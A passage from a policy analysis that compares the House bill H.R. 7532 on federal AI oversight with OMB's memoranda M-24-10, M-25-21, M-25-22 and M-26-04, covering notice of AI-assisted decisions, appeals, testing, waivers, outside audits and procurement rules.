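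There is a reasonable case for this light enforcement. Fining an agency mostly moves public money from one part of the government to another, and a new right to sue could have led agencies to avoid useful tools or to send everyone a meaningless standard notice. Many people can already appeal decisions about their benefits, whether or not AI was involved. If an audit finds problems, Congress can also question officials or change the agency's funding.

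The main reason for doubt is the agencies' poor record with the use-case inventories, which were also mandatory. Audits would probably have worked better for charters than for notices, because an inspector general can compare a list of systems with a list of charters. A missing notice is much harder to find, since the person who should have received it does not know to complain. The TAG Act would have required agencies to collect data on problems with their automated decisions and make it available to GAO and Congress. H.R. 7532 left that requirement out, and did not require agencies to count the notices they sent or the reviews they granted.

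## How the bill related to OMB's memoranda

OMB was already writing rules for agencies' use of AI when the House Oversight Committee took up H.R. 7532. OMB had published a draft memorandum on 1 November 2023 and accepted comments until 5 December. It received about 200 comments, according to its *Guidance on Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use* (2024).

When the committee approved the bill on 7 March 2024, its members could compare it only with a draft of OMB's memorandum. OMB, then directed by Shalanda Young, issued the final version, M-24-10, on 28 March. That memorandum, *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Young, 2024), gave agencies until 1 December 2024 to adopt minimum safeguards for risky AI or stop using it. OMB added M-24-18, on buying AI, in September 2024.

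The House Oversight Committee listed both memoranda in its December 2024 report but did not explain what the bill would add to them. Its main evidence of a remaining problem was a review of the use-case inventories from 2023, before either memorandum existed.

The memoranda stayed in force when President Trump revoked Biden's AI order in January 2025. The revocation did not address actions that agencies had already taken under the order, according to Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy*. Three days later, Trump signed an order calling for OMB to revise both memoranda. On 3 April, Russell Vought, OMB's new director, replaced them with M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025), which sets rules for using AI, and M-25-22, which covers buying it.

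M-25-21 replaced M-24-10 four months after the deadline for M-24-10's safeguards, and gave agencies until 3 April 2026 to document that they had adopted the new ones. The White House list of OMB memoranda, which runs to 24 June 2026, shows no replacement for M-25-21. The only later memorandum on the list that mentions AI in its title is M-26-04, from December 2025, which covers contracts for large language models.

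### The bill and the two memoranda compared

| Subject | H.R. 7532 | M-24-10 (2024) | M-25-21 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | All federal AI systems, but charters only for some | AI that agencies develop, use or buy, outside national security systems | Same |
| Who defines risk | OMB, with no criteria in the bill | OMB, in two categories: "rights-impacting" and "safety-impacting" | OMB, in one category: "high-impact" |
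| Safeguards before use | No specific tests | Impact assessment, real-world testing and independent evaluation | Impact assessment with independent review, and testing |
| Public disclosure | Charters and use-case inventories | Inventories and summaries of waivers | Same |
| Notice of decisions | When AI contributed substantively and meaningfully | When rights-impacting AI led to an adverse decision | No general duty |
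| Appeal | Review independent of the system, as appropriate | Human consideration, where practicable | Human review, when appropriate |
| Responsible official | Chief information officer | Chief AI officer | Chief AI officer |
| Waivers | From publishing a charter, with OMB's advance approval | From safeguards, by the chief AI officer | Same |
| Outside evaluation | Inspectors general every two years; GAO periodically | None required | None required |

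The bill's definition of an AI system came almost word for word from the Advancing American AI Act, but left out the exception for any "common commercial product" that contains AI, such as a word processor. M-25-21 reproduces the Act's whole definition, including the exception. Both memoranda also regulate only the parts of a system that use AI.

The memoranda are also narrower than the bill because their safeguards apply only when the AI's output is "a principal basis" for a decision or action with significant effects. The hypothetical ClaimSort would have needed a charter under the bill, but it might not meet that test. Although its score decides the queue, the agency could say that the examiner's reading of the file is the principal basis for refusing a claim.

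M-25-21 lists purposes for which OMB presumes AI is high-impact. One is safety-critical emergency services, so a model that predicts the spread of wildfires could qualify even if it uses no personal data. Another is screening job applicants. FedScoop reported that the Office of Personnel Management gave more lenient advice on hiring tools, which seems to conflict with that presumption. The advice is compatible with the memorandum only if the AI's output is not a principal basis for the hiring decision, which is hard to judge from outside the agency.

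M-25-21 makes the presumption easier for agencies to rebut. Under M-24-10, only the chief AI officer could rebut it, after a documented risk assessment. M-25-21 lets another appropriate official do so and send the chief AI officer a written explanation.

### Safeguards, notice and oversight

Both memoranda went much further than the bill on testing. H.R. 7532 would have required agencies to reduce risks to "an acceptable level" and to check their controls periodically. Its statement of purposes included regular testing, a way to switch off AI that performs badly, and public benefits that "significantly outweigh" the risks. OMB would have had to pursue those purposes, but the bill set no procedure for meeting them.

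M-24-10 prohibited agencies from using a risky AI system unless its benefits meaningfully outweighed its risks. Agencies also had to test rights-impacting AI for significant differences in performance between demographic groups and consult the communities it affected. M-25-21 still requires an impact assessment, which must cover possible unlawful discrimination and be signed by the official who accepts the risk. It does not separately require testing for demographic differences, and it replaces community consultation with an option for users and the public to submit feedback, where appropriate.

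The largest loss for individuals was M-24-10's notice requirement. Agencies had to tell people when rights-impacting AI led to an adverse decision about them, how to contact the agency and, where applicable, how to appeal. M-24-10 also let people choose a human alternative where practicable, except in uses such as fraud detection. M-25-21 contains no general duty to notify people of decisions and mentions opting out only for pilot programs.

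Vought kept human review and a chance to appeal. If ClaimSort counted as high-impact, a claimant could ask for a person to reconsider the refusal of her claim, but she might not know that software had played a part in it. H.R. 7532 would have required that she be notified, but not that the new reviewer be a person.

The choice of responsible official matters less than it may appear, because an agency can appoint its chief information officer as chief AI officer under either memorandum, provided that person has significant expertise in AI. According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025), accountability for AI will also follow the existing process for government technology, without new layers of approval. The House Oversight Committee had used much the same reasoning when it placed the bill in the chapter on federal information policy.

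The bill and the memoranda differ more on waivers. Under the memoranda, a chief AI officer can waive a safeguard, such as testing, after finding that it would increase overall risk or create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations", and must report the waiver to OMB within 30 days. H.R. 7532 was stricter about waiving publication of a charter, which required OMB's approval in advance.

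Inspectors general can already examine agencies' use of AI. FedScoop reported that the Small Business Administration's inspector general did so in 2026. The bill would have made these reviews regular at every agency with an inspector general. M-24-10 suggested that agencies consider giving their inspector general's office a seat on the internal AI board, but M-25-21 does not.

### Rules for buying AI

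M-24-18 and M-25-22 share many goals, including competition among suppliers and attention to risk, according to JD Supra's *White House Unveils Updated AI Guidelines for Federal Agencies*. Under M-25-22, the newer memorandum, an agency should decide at the start of a purchase whether it involves high-impact AI. If it does, testing, oversight and disclosure requirements apply throughout the purchase. M-25-22 also favors American products.

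Agencies had 200 days to prepare contract terms on ownership and the use of government data, according to FedManager's *New White House AI Guidance Focuses on American Products, Reviewing Risk*. H.R. 7532 would have required OMB guidance on data ownership, a subject OMB covered without the bill.

M-26-04 comes closer to the bill's rule that contractors must supply information. Vought (2025), in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, requires agencies to request four things when they seek bids for a large language model:

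- the developer's policy on acceptable use
- a summary document on the model, system or data, which often describes training, risks and test scores
- guides for users
- a way for users to report outputs that breach the government's principles of truth-seeking and ideological neutrality.

Agencies can ask for more information, such as the results of bias tests, but should avoid demanding sensitive technical data such as model weights (the numbers that determine a model's outputs). The information they request goes to the agency, whereas the bill would have made some of the information it required public through charters.

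Resellers complicate both approaches. M-26-04 acknowledges that what a reseller can provide depends partly on whether the original developer is willing to cooperate. The bill's rule also covered subcontractors, but a developer that only sold its model to a reseller could have argued that it was not a subcontractor.

### The repeals and the new guidance

OMB's memoranda are based partly on section 104 of the AI in Government Act and section 7224(a) and (d) of the Advancing American AI Act. H.R. 7532 would have repealed these provisions and moved much of their content into title 44. OMB would then have had a year to issue new guidance.

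The bill did not specify whether M-24-10 would remain in force until OMB replaced it. The repeal would have taken effect immediately, removing some of the authority that Young had cited. The memorandum would probably have remained in force, because the bill also gave OMB immediate power to oversee federal AI and did not cancel existing guidance.

A clearer drafting problem was that the bill required OMB to use a working group but repealed the group's legal basis, section 7224(d). OMB could have complied in practice by convening the same officials, since the bill already named several agencies for it to consult. But the bill also required the new guidance to avoid conflict with the repealed subsection's requirements, and it is unclear what that would have meant.

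The Congressional Budget Office estimated that the bill would cost $6 million, assuming that existing policy already covered most of it. Most of the projected spending after 2025 fell in 2027 and 2029, at about $1 million in each of those two years, which is consistent with reports every two years.

M-25-21 kept enough of M-24-10 for the office's assumption to remain mostly sound, although the bill would have required agencies to keep notice procedures that OMB no longer required. Agencies now report far more AI uses, so writing the charters would probably cost more.

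### Would the bill have made a difference in April 2025?

The bill's timing would have limited its protection. Even if it had become law on the day of the committee vote, OMB's guidance would not have been due until 7 March 2025, after Trump took office. The Biden administration could have issued the guidance early, but Vought could then have rewritten it within the limits of the statute.

| Requirement | What OMB did in April 2025 | If H.R. 7532 had been law |
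|---|---|---|
| Testing and impact assessments | Kept them for high-impact AI | OMB could have dropped them |
| Tests for demographic differences | Dropped the separate requirement | OMB could have dropped it, but its guidance still had to address unlawful discrimination |
| Notice of adverse decisions | Dropped the general duty | Agencies would have needed procedures, though OMB could have narrowed them |
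| Choice of a human alternative | Dropped it outside pilots | OMB could have dropped it |
| Chief AI officers | Kept them | OMB could have abolished the post |
| Use-case inventories | Kept them | No change, since another statute required them |
| Charters for systems that use records on individuals | No such requirement existed | Congress alone could have abolished them |
| Reviews by inspectors general | No such requirement existed | Congress alone could have abolished them |

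Notice was the only one of the protections removed by OMB that the bill would clearly have preserved. The bill would have done more to protect charters and outside reviews, which neither administration's memoranda required. Codifying M-24-10's safeguards would therefore have required a different bill, one that put testing and impact assessments into statute.

Much of M-24-10 carried over into the new memorandum without legislation. FedScoop noted that the new memorandum kept chief AI officers, their interagency council and a special process for risky uses. Brookings also found the guidance similar to its predecessor. This is some evidence that a memorandum's policies can outlast a change of party when both administrations want similar things. It offers little evidence of what would happen if a future administration wanted to abandon risk management altogether, which is when a statute would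 matter most.

Agencies can also ignore a memorandum that remains in force. Shortly after OMB issued the 2025 memoranda, the analyst Anex-Reis saw "clear tension" between their goals and the government's reported use of AI, according to IAPP's *OMB memos outline government's new AI use procurement standards*. He cited reports that the Department of Government Efficiency, the administration's cost-cutting office, was using AI to help decide whether federal employees should keep their jobs. Under M-25-21, AI used as a principal basis for termination is presumed to be high-impact. The memorandum also states that it creates no rights or obligations for the public, so a dismissed employee would struggle to rely on it in court.

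A statute does not guarantee compliance either. Congress passed the AI in Government Act in December 2020, but OMB still had not issued the required guidance when GAO reported in December 2023. Agencies could not write the plans the act required until they had that guidance. OMB issued it, as M-24-10, more than three years after the act passed.

OMB published its draft guidance within days of Biden's October 2023 order. It may have been preparing the guidance for some time, so the order may not fully explain the timing, but the president's interest seems to have prompted OMB to act faster than the statute had. H.R. 7532 would have set another deadline for OMB, with no penalty for missing it.

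The outside reviews required by H.R. 7532 might have added some pressure, though GAO's experience suggests it would have been modest. GAO made 35 recommendations to 19 agencies in its December 2023 report, and by July 2025 the agencies had carried out only four. OMB officials also declined to meet GAO for a 2025 review of federal AI requirements. A statutory duty to report on OMB's performance would have made such a refusal more awkward, but the bill gave GAO no new power to compel cooperation.

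### The rules now in force

In July 2025, GAO counted 94 current government-wide AI requirements in statutes, executive orders and guidance. The main requirements for agencies' own use of AI still come from M-25-21. Agencies must have a chief AI officer, apply the minimum safeguards to high-impact uses and stop using AI that does not comply. Every two years until 2036, they must also publish plans for following the memorandum, as required by the section of the AI in Government Act that H.R. 7532 would have repealed.

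The annual inventories are more secure because, according to OMB, they are based on the Advancing American AI Act, Trump's 2020 executive order and M-25-21. If an administration withdrew the order and the memorandum, the statute would still apply. Unless OMB extends them, M-26-04 will expire in December 2027 and the council of chief AI officers in April 2030.

In May 2026 Ted Lieu, with Zach Nunn and Don Beyer, introduced a bill on risk management, which H.R. 7532 had mostly left to OMB. U.S. Congress' *Federal Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Act of 2026* (2026), numbered H.R. 8819, would require agencies to use the National Institute of Standards and Technology's AI Risk Management Framework, which is otherwise voluntary. Its stated purpose does not mention public charters. The House referred it to the Committee on Science, Space, and Technology, a different committee from the one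 that had approved H.R. 7532.
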